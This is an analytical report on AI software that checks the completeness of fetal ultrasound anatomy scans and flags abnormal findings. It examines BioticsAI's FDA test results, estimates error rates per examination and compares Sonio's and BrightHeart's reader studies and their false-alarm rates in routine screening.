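The software shows the same red mark in all three cases, so the clinician first has to look at the image. If the cisterna magna is visible, the software probably made an error. If it is not visible, a second image from a better angle may show it. If several good images still do not, the clinician has reason to suspect an abnormality and examine the brain and spine more closely. A sonographer who assumes every red mark means a poor image could miss this sign of an abnormality.

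If the clinic sends the images only after the examination, the patient may already have gone home, and the same red mark could mean a second appointment.

### Present but malformed

A green mark can also mislead a user who takes it to mean "normal". The cisterna magna can be too large as well as absent, and an enlarged one sometimes accompanies a malformed cerebellum. The software could correctly mark both structures green, because both are there. BioticsAI's structure list also has no separate entry for the vermis, the middle part of the cerebellum, which ISUOG (2020) labels in its brain images. A cerebellum missing part of its vermis might still count as found.

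Software can use a segmentation to judge more than whether a structure is present. *Automatic Quality Assessment of First Trimester Crown-Rump-Length Ultrasound Images* (2025) describes a system that checks images used to measure the fetus from head to bottom in early pregnancy. It uses the gap between chin and chest to judge whether the fetus is lying in a neutral position. The system scores each of seven such criteria 1 or 0 and accepts an image if the total is above 3. But these criteria, too, assess only the image's suitability, and a well-positioned fetus can still have a malformation. Software that labels abnormal findings performs a different task, so it needs separate evidence.

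Day, Venturini and colleagues ran their research tool on scans of 48 fetuses, half of them with known heart defects. The tool extracted at least one clip for each of five heart views in every fetus, including three with transposition of the great arteries and one with hypoplastic left heart syndrome, a severe underdevelopment of the left side of the heart. A checklist of views would therefore have been complete for all 48 and could not have separated the healthy hearts from the affected ones. Because the tool itself labeled the clips, some may not have shown the intended view, which would make a complete checklist even weaker evidence of a normal heart.

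### The heart views

The limits of BioticsAI's checklist matter most for the heart, where the software identifies only the four-chamber view as a separate plane. GLOWM's *Second- and Third-Trimester Ultrasound Screening for Congenital Heart Defects*, an article for clinicians, describes the sequence that ISUOG recommends. The sonographer starts at the stomach and sweeps up through the chest to the four-chamber view, then images the left outflow tract, which leads to the aorta, and the right outflow tract, which leads to the pulmonary artery. The sequence ends with the three-vessel-and-trachea view, which shows both arteries alongside the superior vena cava, a large vein that returns blood to the heart.

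BioticsAI's software groups the four-chamber view, both outflow-tract views and two vessel views under one region label, "heart screening planes". An image of any one of the five gets the label. If a sonographer saved several four-chamber images and none of the other four views, the software would still correctly report that the scan included heart screening planes.

The structure labels could reveal the missing views. The software looks for both outflow tracts, the aorta, the pulmonary artery and the superior vena cava, and could mark them red if no image shows them. This is a useful safeguard, but less specific than checking for each view. The filter permits these structures anywhere in the heart group, so finding the aorta does not show which view the sonographer captured. The individual outflow views may appear in yellow on the checklist, since guidelines ask for them and the software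 does not identify them separately. However, BioticsAI does not list its yellow items in the FDA summary.

These views matter because transposition and coarctation may not be evident in the four-chamber view alone (ISUOG, 2023). The aorta and pulmonary artery cross as they leave the ventricles in a normal heart, but usually run side by side in transposition.

A complete set of structure labels may not reveal some heart defects. In transposition, both great arteries are present, so the software could find both and mark them green without checking which ventricle each one comes from. Coarctation poses the same problem because the narrowed aorta is still present. The clinician therefore has to judge the size, position and connections of the structures in a heart view, since counting them is not enough, as ISUOG stresses.

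### Corrections and the finished report

The user can correct the software's results during or after the examination. If the software has put the wrong picture in the transcerebellar slot, the user can remove it and assign another. The user can also change a structure's status from "not found" to "found" or the reverse. Changing it to "not found" matters when the software has mistaken a shadow for the cisterna magna, because a sonographer who sees a false green mark has no prompt to take another image.

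When the user presses "Confirm Screening Results", the software fills in a report template with the planes and structures. This is the last check before the results enter the report, so a user who presses the button without looking at the images could confirm an error. Iraola Iribarren described the software generating a report for the doctor to read after the scan, but did not mention this confirmation step. Clinicians can also write the report themselves, using BioticsAI's image viewer and templates without the AI.

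Bustami told Cure in 2024 that producing a report by hand typically takes up to 15 minutes. If so, the eight minutes the company claims to save per patient would cut that time by at least half. Both numbers come from the company, and time spent reviewing and correcting the checklist would reduce the saving.

The software then exports the report to the clinic's image archive as a DICOM structured report. As *Structured reporting* explains, this format can link text to images and uses standard codes, so other programs can read the contents. Templates, rather than the format itself, determine what a report should contain. DICOM (2025) includes a template for obstetric and gynaecological ultrasound, but BioticsAI does not specify in the FDA summary whether its software uses it. A clinic would need to know this before relying on its record system to sort the results into the right fields.

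## The laboratory test behind the clearance

BioticsAI supported its application with a standalone test. It ran the software on stored images, with no clinician involved, and compared the results with reference labels, which it treated as correct. According to the FDA summary, the test used 11,186 images from 296 patients at one US site, which had several ultrasound units. The patients varied in age, ethnicity, weight and stage of pregnancy. Some were carrying twins, and some fetuses had abnormalities.

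Keeping these images separate from the development data mattered because a network can partly memorise its training images, and testing it on them would overstate how well it handles new ones.

### Body regions and planes

In this test, sensitivity and specificity describe images rather than patients. For the four-chamber view, sensitivity is the share of true four-chamber images that the software recognised. Specificity is the share of all other images that it kept out of that category.

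The software had an overall sensitivity of 93.4% and a specificity of 98.9% across the five body regions. Sensitivity was 95.5% for the head, 95.3% for the abdomen, 94.4% for the face, 91.9% for the limbs and 91.2% for heart planes, so the software failed to recognise about one heart image in eleven.

For the 13 standard planes, sensitivity was 96.0% and specificity 99.7%. The individual results, from weakest to strongest, were:

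| Plane | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Eye sockets and lenses | 89.7% (86.3–92.7) | 99.9% |
| Spine, lengthwise | 90.9% (89.1–92.7) | 99.5% |
| Transthalamic (brain) | 92.3% (89.9–94.5) | 99.2% |
| Kidneys | 95.3% (92.7–97.3) | 99.8% |
| Thigh bone | 95.5% (94.4–96.6) | 99.2% |
| Bladder | 96.0% (94.0–97.7) | 99.8% |
| Umbilical cord insertion | 96.5% (94.7–98.3) | 99.8% |
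| Four-chamber heart | 96.9% (95.4–98.3) | 99.7% |
| Transventricular (brain) | 97.5% (96.4–98.4) | 100.0% |
| Upper lip, nose and nostrils | 98.1% (96.8–99.3) | 99.9% |
| Stomach and umbilical vein | 99.0% (98.2–99.7) | 100.0% |
| Transcerebellar (brain) | 99.8% (99.4–100.0) | 100.0% |
| Facial profile | 100.0% (100.0–100.0) | 99.9% |

The 96.0% is the plain average of these 13 sensitivities, which vary widely. The software missed about one in ten images of the eye sockets but almost none of the transcerebellar plane.

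Researchers have mostly tested software on planes that are easier to tell apart than the three brain planes, according to *Challenging DINOv3 Foundation Model under Low Inter-Class Variability*. BioticsAI's results are reassuring for two of the three, but not for the transthalamic plane. Confusion with the other two planes probably isn't the main reason the software missed transthalamic images. Specificity for both of those planes rounds to 100%, so the software can rarely have labeled a transthalamic image as either one. It more likely left most of the missed images without a plane label.

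### From single images to whole examinations

A clinic needs to know how often the checklist for a whole examination is right. The FDA summary has no such figure, but the plane results allow a rough estimate. Suppose a sonographer captures all 13 planes and saves one image of each. Suppose also that the software's errors are independent, so that missing one plane makes it no more likely to miss another. The chance that it recognises all 13 is then the product of the sensitivities:

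0.897 × 0.909 × 0.923 × … × 1.000 ≈ 0.58

The software would therefore wrongly mark at least one plane as missing in about 42% of complete examinations. On average, it would wrongly mark about one plane as missing for every two of these examinations.

Unlike that average, the 42% assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster in the same difficult examinations, the share of examinations affected could fall as low as 10%, the miss rate for the eye sockets alone. If no examination had more than one error, the share would be 52%.

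Real examinations may have fewer false gaps because sonographers often save several images of a plane, and the software needs to recognise only one. With two images of each plane and independent errors, about 3% of complete examinations would have a false gap. But errors on two images of the same fetus are rarely independent, since an awkward position can spoil both. For images like those in the test, the true rate is probably between 3% and 42%.

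Extra images also increase the risk of the opposite error, in which the software puts the wrong image in a slot that should be empty. Suppose the sonographer never captured the four-chamber view but saved 38 other images, the average number per patient in the test. At a specificity of 99.7%, the chance that the software accepts at least one of them as a four-chamber view is 1 − 0.997³⁸, or about 11%. For the transthalamic plane, which has a specificity of 99.2%, the chance is about 26%.

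These estimates also assume independence and may be too high. A user who opens the image can also reject it. Still, this error is more serious than a false gap, because a false green mark removes the prompt to go back for the missing view. BioticsAI could calculate both error rates from its existing data by counting examinations instead of images.

### Structures and image quality

For anatomical structures, BioticsAI reported sensitivity twice, once for images of diagnostically acceptable quality and once for all images.

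| Region (number of structures) | Sensitivity, acceptable images | Sensitivity, all images | Specificity, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head (12) | 94.8% | 88.1% | 99.1% |
| Abdomen (9) | 95.3% | 91.9% | 98.3% |
| Face (9) | 98.3% | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| Spine (2) | 99.2% | 97.5% | 92.7% |
| Chest and heart (16) | 97.8% | 92.5% | 98.9% |

Image quality greatly affects how many structures the software misses. It missed 5.2% of head structures on acceptable images and 11.9% on all images. For chest and heart structures, the figures were 2.2% and 7.5%.

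Results on the poor images alone must be even worse than those for "all images", which include the acceptable ones. If poor images made up a quarter of the head results, for example, sensitivity on them would be about 68%. The actual proportion is not public.

If the software misses a structure that even an expert can barely make out, such as the cisterna magna in a poor image, the red mark may usefully prompt the sonographer to take a clearer picture. But false red marks take time to check. If the software had one image in which to find each structure, these results would imply between one and two false red marks per examination on acceptable images, and nearly four at the quality of the full test set. Users who see several false marks in every scan may start to ignore the marks.

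Specificity was lowest for the spine, where the software reported a structure about 7% of the time when it was not visible. One of the two spinal structures is the skin over the spine, which has a gap in open spina bifida. The 7% doesn't measure how often the software would miss that gap, because a structure can also be out of view in an image of a healthy fetus.

### Details missing from the public summary

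BioticsAI does not say in the summary who made the reference labels, how many people checked each image or how they settled disagreements. Experts can differ over whether a faint structure is visible, so the labelling method affects every figure in the tables. If the same people labelled the training and test images, the software could also score well by reproducing their habits. BioticsAI also does not say who decided which images were diagnostically acceptable.

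The number of fetuses with abnormalities is also missing. If the test group matched the 2% to 3% rate in the general population, only six to nine of the 296 pregnancies would have been affected. BioticsAI may have deliberately included more.

These cases matter because software can fail on anatomy unlike its training images. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetric Anomaly Scan* describes SONO, a research system trained only on normal hearts. It found heart structures well in 40 normal cases but very poorly in 14 with congenital heart defects. SONO's developers used such failures as a sign of disease, but in a completeness check they would appear as red marks.

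BioticsAI calculated the confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the test data and measuring how much the result varies between them. The company does not state whether it drew individual images or whole patients. Images from one patient share a fetus, a body and often a sonographer, so they provide less information than the same number of images from different patients. Even a slight correlation (0.05) between images from the same patient would reduce the 11,186 images to the equivalent of about 3,900 unrelated ones and make an interval for the whole set about 1.7 times wider than if all the images were unrelated.

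The thigh-bone interval, 94.4% to 96.6%, is about as narrow as it would be with 1,400 unrelated images, or between four and five per patient. BioticsAI therefore either drew individual images or found little similarity among images from the same patient. If it drew individual images, the true uncertainty is probably larger than the tables show.

Bootstrapping also fails when the test data contain no errors, which explains the interval of 100.0% to 100.0% for the facial profile. If the software recognised all of 300 unrelated profile images, for example, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%.

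### Consistency across patients and hospitals

Bustami told TechCrunch that it had been critical to show "consistent performance across patient subgroups, not just in idealized cases", Davis reported. Digital Watch also described consistency across diverse populations as a focus of development. The FDA summary partly supports this, saying that BioticsAI validated performance by body mass index, maternal age, stage of pregnancy, race or ethnicity, twin pregnancy and presence of abnormalities "when appropriate". But it doesn't give the results for these groups or their sizes. FDA reviewers may have seen the figures, and the claim may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

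If a group is small, the test could miss a large difference in the software's performance. Suppose 30 patients belonged to a particular ethnic group and the software recognised the four-chamber view in 29 of them. That is 97%, in line with the overall result, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 83% to 99%, so the software could be missing one view in six in that group.

The software's performance seems most likely to differ by body mass index, because obesity makes good images harder to obtain. *Technical and Maternal Factors Associated with Fetal Anatomic Survey Completion in Higher BMI Groups* (Tvina, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) covers 574 patients with an index of 40 or more. Sonographers completed fewer than half of their anatomy scans at the first attempt, and the heart was the most common problem. *Impact of Maternal Obesity on Ultrasound Clearance Rates of Fetal Cardiac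 and Spine Anatomy* (Stokes, Kostamo and colleagues, 2026) reports an initial completion rate of 28% for patients with an index of 50 or more, rising to 76% with repeat scans. BioticsAI's results show that sensitivity falls when poor images are included. Its software will probably miss more structures in patients with obesity, unless it copes unusually well with the images that obesity produces.

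Checking one characteristic at a time can also mislead. *Intersectional Disentangling of Temporal and Acquisition Bias in Fetal Ultrasound* (2026) examined software that estimates fetal weight. The largest errors occurred in scans that were extreme in both image scale and the time between scan and birth. Because the two varied together, checking either one alone could not establish whether it caused the errors. Body mass index and stage of pregnancy could also vary together, since patients with incomplete scans return later for another.

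Outside researchers have little public data to fill these gaps. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) notes that ultrasound is absent from research on fairness in medical AI, largely because public image collections lack patients' demographic details.

Using images from a single site adds further uncertainty, because the sonographers there probably follow the same protocol and the patients come from one area. BioticsAI kept the test images separate from its development data, but the summary does not rule out that both came from the same hospital. If they did, the test would show how the software handles new patients at a familiar hospital, which is easier than handling a new hospital. Deuster and Khalil list differences in patients, machines, scanning protocols, operators' technique and level of care among the reasons that models lose accuracy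 in new settings.

The size of the loss varies widely. In the plane-recognition study by Barrientos and colleagues, the best fully retrained model did as well on African images as on Spanish ones, but accuracy fell from 95% to 92% for another model, ResNet50, and from 92% to 86% for a third, MOFO. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Perinatal Care Pathways*, a review of reviews, reports that sensitivity fell to about 80% when researchers applied models from well-resourced settings to African patients. These comparisons change the population, equipment and operators together, so they cannot show that ethnicity caused the drop.

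Changing the ultrasound machine can reduce software's accuracy a great deal or very little. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested software that measured the head to within 2.3 mm on average in hospital images. On images from a cheap handheld probe, the average error rose to 16.1 mm, although that test had only 18 images. By contrast, *UniFLM* (2026) describes software for outlining the thigh bone that did only about 3% worse on a public collection of images from several centres and two makes of machine.

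Thigh bones may be an easy case because they are bright and simple in shape. A handheld probe is also a much bigger change than moving between two hospitals that both use GE machines, as BioticsAI's clearance requires. A large drop at a second US hospital therefore seems unlikely, but a drop of a few percentage points would not be surprising. Even that would matter for a checklist, because if sensitivity for each of the 13 planes were three points lower, the chance of recognising all 13 from single images would fall from 58% to about 38%.

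### How Sonio Detect's tests compare

Sonio has run a standalone test on each of three versions of Sonio Detect. Innolitics reproduces the summary for the first version, and the FDA published the summary for the second, which was the predicate for BioticsAI's product. An FDA summary (2026) describes the third version, which the agency cleared on 16 March 2026, after it had cleared BioticsAI's product. The table gives results for the second and third trimesters.

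| | Sonio Detect, version 1 | Sonio Detect, version 2 | BioticsAI | Sonio Detect, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | July 2023 | April 2024 | December 2025 | March 2026 |
| Test images | 17,885 | 36,769 | 11,186 | 22,496 |
| Sites | 7, in the US, France and Germany | Not given | 1, in the US | Not given |
| Makes of machine | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sensitivity for planes | 91.9% | 93.7% (18 planes) | 96.0% (13 planes) | 90.1% (40 planes) |
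| Brain structures: sensitivity / specificity | 85.7% / 96.3% | 93.4% / 94.9% | 88.1% / 99.1% | 94.1% / 95.1% |
| Chest and heart structures: sensitivity / specificity | 90.0% / 98.2% | 91.9% / 97.6% | 92.5% / 98.9% | 91.4% / 96.3% |

BioticsAI's test was the smallest and used the narrowest range of equipment. Its software had the highest sensitivity for planes, but this does not show that it is the better product, because each company used its own images and BioticsAI's list of planes is shorter. Sonio's sensitivity fell from 93.7% to 90.1% between versions 2 and 3 as its list grew from 18 planes to 40, probably because the added planes included harder views.

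For brain structures, BioticsAI's sensitivity was about five percentage points lower than that of Sonio's second version, but its specificity was about four points higher. A company can trade one for the other by moving the cut-off at which its software reports a structure as present. The two products may therefore be about equally good at recognising brain anatomy and differ mainly in where their cut-offs are set.

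Sonio's summaries do not give the number of patients, which BioticsAI does, and they list subgroups without results. The subgroup list for version 3 is longer than BioticsAI's and includes image quality, geography and make of machine.

The study of Sonio software by Morisset and colleagues had a stronger design than BioticsAI's test. Its 34,001 images came from 69 centres in the United States, Europe and Africa, and 18 expert sonographers set the reference labels. Sensitivity for the 41 planes of the second and third trimesters was 90.6%, and performance was consistent across machines, regions, ages, body mass indexes and ethnicities. However, four of the five authors worked for Sonio, and the abstract's text gives no figures for individual groups.

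### What a standalone test can establish

The FDA cleared BioticsAI's software to recognise planes and structures, and a standalone test measures that ability directly. The company can run thousands of images through the software and count the correct answers, without clinicians' skill affecting the result. It can also repeat the test on the same images after changing the software. Sonio stated in all three of its summaries that clinical studies were "not necessary" to establish equivalence, and BioticsAI's summary does not report any either.

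A standalone test cannot show that BioticsAI's software helps clinicians find more abnormalities. For the software to lead to an extra diagnosis, it must first detect that a view or structure is missing. The sonographer must then trust the red mark and obtain a better image, the abnormality must be visible in that image, and someone must recognise it. BioticsAI's test covers only the first step, measured by the number of correct labels.

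A reader study can measure the last step by adding clinicians. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, for example, 13 physicians interpreted the same 750 images with and without Sonio Suspect, the company's separate product for abnormal findings. But the images in a reader study are also fixed in advance, so the clinicians can't go back to the patient for a missing view.

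## Reader studies of software that marks abnormal findings

The FDA has cleared other companies' products to mark abnormal findings, a capability that headlines credited to BioticsAI. Sonio Suspect marks eight in the head, chest and abdomen, and BrightHeart's Fetal EchoScan marks eight in the heart. Sonio and BrightHeart had to test their software both on its own and with physicians. BioticsAI, whose indications cover only views and structures, could rely on a standalone test.

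### The rule for diagnostic software

Both products come under 21 CFR 892.2060, the FDA's regulation for software that helps clinicians judge whether a lesion could be cancer. Its special controls, listed in the government's online eCFR under *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, require the manufacturer to test the software alone and to provide results showing that it "improves reader performance" in the intended population. The test cases must include enough patients from important subgroups to estimate performance in each, and the labelling must warn users of situations in which the software may fail.

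Neither company named a fetal product as its predicate. Sonio chose Koios DS, which assesses breast lesions and thyroid nodules. BrightHeart chose EchoGo Pro, which checks stress ultrasound scans of adult hearts for coronary artery disease. Similarity to these predicates is poor evidence that a product can recognise a malformed fetal heart, so the main evidence for both companies' products comes from their own tests.

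The FDA may not always review such tests before a product goes on sale. In October 2025 a manufacturer asked the agency to exempt several types of radiology AI, including this one, from part of the 510(k) process in exchange for added special controls, according to the American College of Radiology.

### How a reader study works

In a reader study, a panel of experts first decides which stored cases contain an abnormal finding. Physicians who have not seen the panel's answers then read every case twice, once with the software's results on the screen and once without, in what is called a fully crossed design. The two readings are at least four weeks apart so that the physicians forget the cases. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* explains that health authorities often expect this design because readers vary so much. If one group of physicians used the software and another did not, the first group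 might do better simply because its members were more skilled, so a crossed study compares each physician's results with the software only to that same physician's results without it.

The usual measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. It uses the physicians' confidence as well as their yes-or-no answers. Suppose a physician rates three abnormal images 9, 6 and 3 for suspicion, and three normal ones 5, 2 and 1. If a score of 6 or more counts as abnormal, the physician catches two of the three abnormal images with no false alarms. If the cut-off drops to 3, the physician catches all three but raises one false alarm. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off.

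The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. The example has nine pairs of one abnormal and one normal image, and the abnormal image scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that every abnormal image scores higher than every normal one.

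A physician who becomes more suspicious will find more abnormalities but also raise more false alarms, which only moves them along the same ROC curve. The area under that curve (AUC) rises only if they get better at telling abnormal cases from normal ones. AUC does not depend on how common abnormalities are, so a physician with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms in a clinic when abnormalities are rare.

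### Sonio Suspect

The FDA (2025) cleared Sonio Suspect (K243614) on 21 February 2025 for use between 11 and 41 weeks of gestation. The software identifies the view, locates the structures in it and then assesses each finding linked to that view. It reports each finding as "suspected", "not suspected" or, if it lacks the information it needs, "can't be analyzed". The physician can overrule the software. It covers eight findings, including malposition of the great vessels, which includes transposition.

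Sonio's standalone test used 8,745 images from 1,115 examinations at 75 sites. Sensitivity was 93.2% and specificity 90.8%, but each is a simple average of eight separate results. The reader study used 750 images from 287 examinations at 47 sites, and a third of the images contained one of the findings. The 13 readers were five specialists in high-risk pregnancy, six obstetrician-gynaecologists and two radiologists.

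| Finding | Software alone: sensitivity / specificity | Physicians' AUC without software | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great arteries in the wrong position | 87.7% / 93.3% | 0.616 | 0.872 |
| One of three heart vessels missing or an unusual size | 95.9% / 81.5% | 0.736 | 0.904 |
| Ventricles unbalanced, or one missing | 90.0% / 81.7% | 0.742 | 0.916 |
| Chest organs in mirror image | 96.1% / 95.8% | 0.616 | 0.906 |
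| Abdominal organs in mirror image | 99.3% / 99.3% | 0.696 | 0.953 |
| No single stomach bubble visible, or stomach too large | 88.0% / 96.4% | 0.840 | 0.955 |
| Cavum septi pellucidi absent | 91.1% / 92.5% | 0.567 | 0.884 |
| Corpus callosum (the band joining the halves of the brain) absent | 97.6% / 85.9% | 0.646 | 0.899 |
| Overall | 93.2% / 90.8% | 0.689 | 0.909 |

The aided AUC of 90.0% in the text of the FDA summary is almost certainly an error. The same text gives an improvement of 21.9 percentage points, which is inconsistent with a rise from 68.9% unaided to 90.0%. The summary's results table and the published account, *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, both give an aided AUC of 0.909.

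With the software, the physicians' sensitivity rose from 54.2% to 88.5% and their specificity from 80.7% to 87.9%. Sensitivity improved for all 13 physicians, by 18 to 66 percentage points, but specificity fell by up to 5 points for three of them. The average time per image fell from 40 seconds to 23. The physicians' agreement with each other rose from 0.26 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. This increase is less impressive than it looks, because people who see the same suggestion tend to agree whether or not it is right.

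Without the software, the physicians were barely better than chance at noticing an absent cavum septi pellucidi. This may be partly because nobody had told them which findings the study would count, so they had to think of each possible abnormality themselves. The software listed the findings relevant to the view and assessed each one. A printed list of the eight findings might have produced some of the same improvement, but the study did not test this. The physicians also had only single still images, which made the task harder than reading a whole examination, and not all of them worked mainly with fetal ultrasound.

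The software disagreed with the expert panel in 12% of cases. Physicians using it made the same error 70% of the time when it missed a finding and 76% of the time when it raised a false alarm. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* treats the errors that physicians corrected as a sign that people and software complement each other, but the physicians repeated most of the software's errors, which suggests otherwise. Without help, the same physicians wrongly called about 19% of normal images abnormal, so the 76% rate suggests that the software's false alarms misled some of them, although these images may also have been unusually difficult.

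The physicians using the software scored slightly lower than the software alone had in the larger standalone test. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different images, but much of the physicians' improvement probably came from accepting the software's answers.

The experts who set the reference standard judged each image alone, without knowing the eventual diagnosis. The study therefore measured how well physicians agreed with the experts about the images. It did not follow the pregnancies to learn which babies had a malformation.

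### Sonio Suspect inside other makers' machines

On 4 June 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a second version of Sonio Suspect (K261519), four weeks after receiving the application. The original runs in the cloud, and the physician opens it in a web browser. For the new version, Sonio rewrote the code in C++ so that other manufacturers can build the software into their ultrasound machines. The indications, the trained model and its cut-offs stayed the same.

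Sonio repeated the standalone test on the same images and found a sensitivity of 92.5% and a specificity of 90.4%. The largest change was for mirror-image abdominal organs, where specificity fell from 99.3% to 97.4%. That is still high, but false alarms for this finding rose from 0.7% to 2.6% of normal images.

The summary describes no new reader study, which is reasonable for the algorithm itself because its results hardly changed. But the ultrasound machine's manufacturer now designs the screen that displays those results, and the way a result is displayed can affect whether a physician notices or believes it. The original study cannot show how physicians will respond to a different display.

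### Fetal EchoScan

The FDA cleared the first version of Fetal EchoScan (K242342) on 14 November 2024, for single pregnancies at 18 to 24 weeks. It analyses video clips and needs interpretable clips of the four-chamber view and both outflow tracts. Four of its eight findings concern proportion: a heart too large for the chest, and a size mismatch between the two ventricles, between the valves leading into them, or between the valves leading out. Sonographers in the Dutch audit had overlooked signs of this kind in cases of coarctation. The other four findings are an artery that straddles the wall between the ventricles, a hole where the heart's inner walls meet, abnormally arranged outflow tracts, and a heart tilted at the wrong angle.

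BrightHeart tested the software alone on 877 examinations from 11 centres in the United States and France. Three paediatric cardiologists decided by majority whether each finding was present. The software occasionally returned "inconclusive", so the company calculated its results twice. With inconclusive examinations counted as negative, sensitivity and specificity for any finding were both 97.7%. With them counted as positive, sensitivity was 98.7% and specificity was 96.3%.

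These percentages describe whole examinations, which makes them more useful to a clinic than Sonio's averages for images. *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Fetal Ultrasound Findings* (Zelop, Lam-Rachlin and colleagues, 2025) also reports that 280 of the 877 fetuses had a known severe heart defect. The cardiologists saw at least one of the eight findings in 278 of them, so the list is well chosen. The software flagged 271 of the 280 (96.8%), missed five and was inconclusive for four.

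In the reader study, 14 physicians each read 200 examinations with and without the software. Their AUC for detecting any finding rose from 0.825 to 0.974, their sensitivity from 78.2% to 93.5% and their specificity from 75.9% to 97.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement in AUC was 0.066 to 0.232. Even an improvement of 0.066 would be worthwhile, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the study had few readers and they differed considerably.

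*Oral Plenary Session 1* (Lam-Rachlin, Punn and colleagues, 2025), presented at a medical meeting in January 2025, almost certainly describes the same experiment as the earlier publication. It reports the same number of physicians and examinations and, after rounding, the same results. The later journal article, *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Software to Aid in the Identification of Ultrasound Findings* (2025), repeats them and is almost certainly about the same experiment too. Four of the people who presented the experiment worked for BrightHeart, and no independent team has confirmed the result in these publications.

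The presentation and the article add that half of the 200 examinations had at least one suspicious finding, and that the readers were seven obstetrician-gynaecologists and seven specialists in high-risk pregnancy. Reading time fell from 274 seconds to 226 per examination. Physicians with less than three years' experience improved the most, with their AUC rising from 0.80 to 0.98, according to AuntMinnie's *AI assistance improves CHD detection on prenatal ultrasound*. That group must have been small, since there were only 14 readers.

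BrightHeart has used the same reader study to support two later versions. On 2 May 2025 the FDA cleared version 1.1 (K251071), which keeps the algorithm and adds a web interface. BrightHeart's *510(k) Summary* (2025) for version 1.2 (K252294) covers display on other companies' screens. The company describes the algorithms of versions 1.1 and 1.2 as "the exact same" in one passage and "similar" in another. "Similar" is probably right, because the standalone results on the same 877 examinations changed slightly, to a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 97.0%.

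Version 1.2 is also intended for a wider group of users. The earlier indications named obstetricians and specialists in high-risk pregnancy, but the new ones refer only to "interpreting physicians". That could include radiologists, whom the reader study did not test. BrightHeart sells this version as B-Right Screen Fetal Heart, according to its *Product Regulatory Information*. Mount Sinai reports that a New York imaging practice began using the company's software in 2025.

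### False alarms in ordinary screening

Both reader studies contained a far higher share of abnormal cases than a clinic would see. To estimate what happens when abnormalities are rare, suppose Sonio Suspect checks 10,000 scans and 1% of the fetuses have one of the eight findings it looks for. Suppose also that it gives one result per scan, with the 93.2% sensitivity and 90.8% specificity measured in the standalone test.

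| | Finding present | No finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 93 | 911 | 1,004 |
| No alarm | 7 | 8,989 | 8,996 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 93 of the 1,004 alarms, or about 9%, would be correct. In the reader study, where a third of the images were abnormal, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 84% of alarms correct. A physician who accepted an alarm would therefore usually be right in the study but wrong in a clinic. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because it lowers the chance of a finding from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,300.

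The 1% is a round number for illustration. AuntMinnie reports that heart defects occur in 1% to 2% of pregnancies and that about a quarter of them are severe, but Sonio's list leaves out many heart defects and includes findings elsewhere in the body. The calculation also holds only if the sonographer captured the relevant views and the software performs as well in the clinic as in the test.

The least realistic assumption is that the software gives one verdict per scan. Sonio Suspect gives a separate verdict for each finding, and each can be a false alarm. The check of the three heart vessels has a specificity of 81.5%, so it alone would produce about 1,830 false alarms in 9,900 normal scans, twice the total in the table. If errors were independent across the seven findings that the software can assess without a manually labelled view, 47% of normal scans would have at least one false alarm,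 and only about 2% of flagged scans would contain a real finding.

The software may raise fewer false alarms on routine scans. Sonio added fetuses with confirmed diagnoses to its test set, and even the normal images from those examinations may be harder to judge than images of healthy fetuses. An alarm also only prompts the physician to look again. In the reader study, physicians rejected about a quarter of the software's false alarms. At that rate, about 690 of the 911 false alarms in the table would remain after the physician's review, but a physician with the whole examination available could probably dismiss many more.

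Fetal EchoScan would raise fewer false alarms. At the same 1% prevalence, counting inconclusive results as negative, it would correctly flag about 98 of 10,000 scans and wrongly flag about 228, so 30% of its alarms would be correct. But the findings it marks are signs of severe heart defects, which by AuntMinnie's figures occur in 0.25% to 0.5% of pregnancies. At those rates, 10% to 18% of its alarms would be correct.

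This tradeoff might still be worthwhile, because an unnecessary fetal echocardiogram takes time and causes worry, while a missed transposition can put a newborn's life at risk. It depends on how many specialist appointments are available and how many defects the clinic already finds without the software, neither of which a reader study measures.

### Stored cases and real patients

The physicians' results without software suggest that they behaved differently than they would at work. In BrightHeart's study, they raised a false alarm in 24% of normal examinations. In Cochrane's review, the false-alarm rate of a single mid-pregnancy scan was about 0.2%. Some of this gap may come from different ways of counting, since screening statistics may leave out suspicions that a specialist quickly dismisses, but the gap seems too large for this to explain all of it. Physicians who know they are in a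 study and keep seeing abnormal hearts have good reason to call a doubtful case abnormal, especially since they know that no patient will need another examination as a result.

This matters most for the claim that the software reduces false alarms. BrightHeart's readers gained 21 percentage points of specificity, but a clinic whose specificity is already above 99% can gain less than one point. Software with a specificity of 97.7% could easily increase false alarms there. The improvement in sensitivity is more likely to carry over to clinics, because routine screening misses about half of heart defects that need surgery in infancy. The size of the improvement could still differ, since physicians may be more or less attentive in a clinic than in a test.

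Case selection also limits how many missed defects the results apply to. BrightHeart included only examinations with interpretable clips of all three required views. In the Dutch audit, about half of the missed heart defects had inadequate images, and BrightHeart's study would have excluded most such cases. The improvement therefore applies mainly to defects that are visible but go unrecognised, which made up 31% of the Dutch misses. Sonio did not filter its images for quality, so its study is closer to everyday practice in this respect, although its readers had no video.

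None of these results applies to BioticsAI's software, which has no output for a small ventricle, a straddling artery or a mirror-image stomach. The closest overlap is the cavum septi pellucidi, which BioticsAI's software would mark "not found" where Sonio Suspect reports a suspected abnormality. A physician could respond very differently to the two messages. The two companies also trained separate models, so the improvement Sonio measured for this finding cannot be used to predict what a red mark from BioticsAI's software would achieve.

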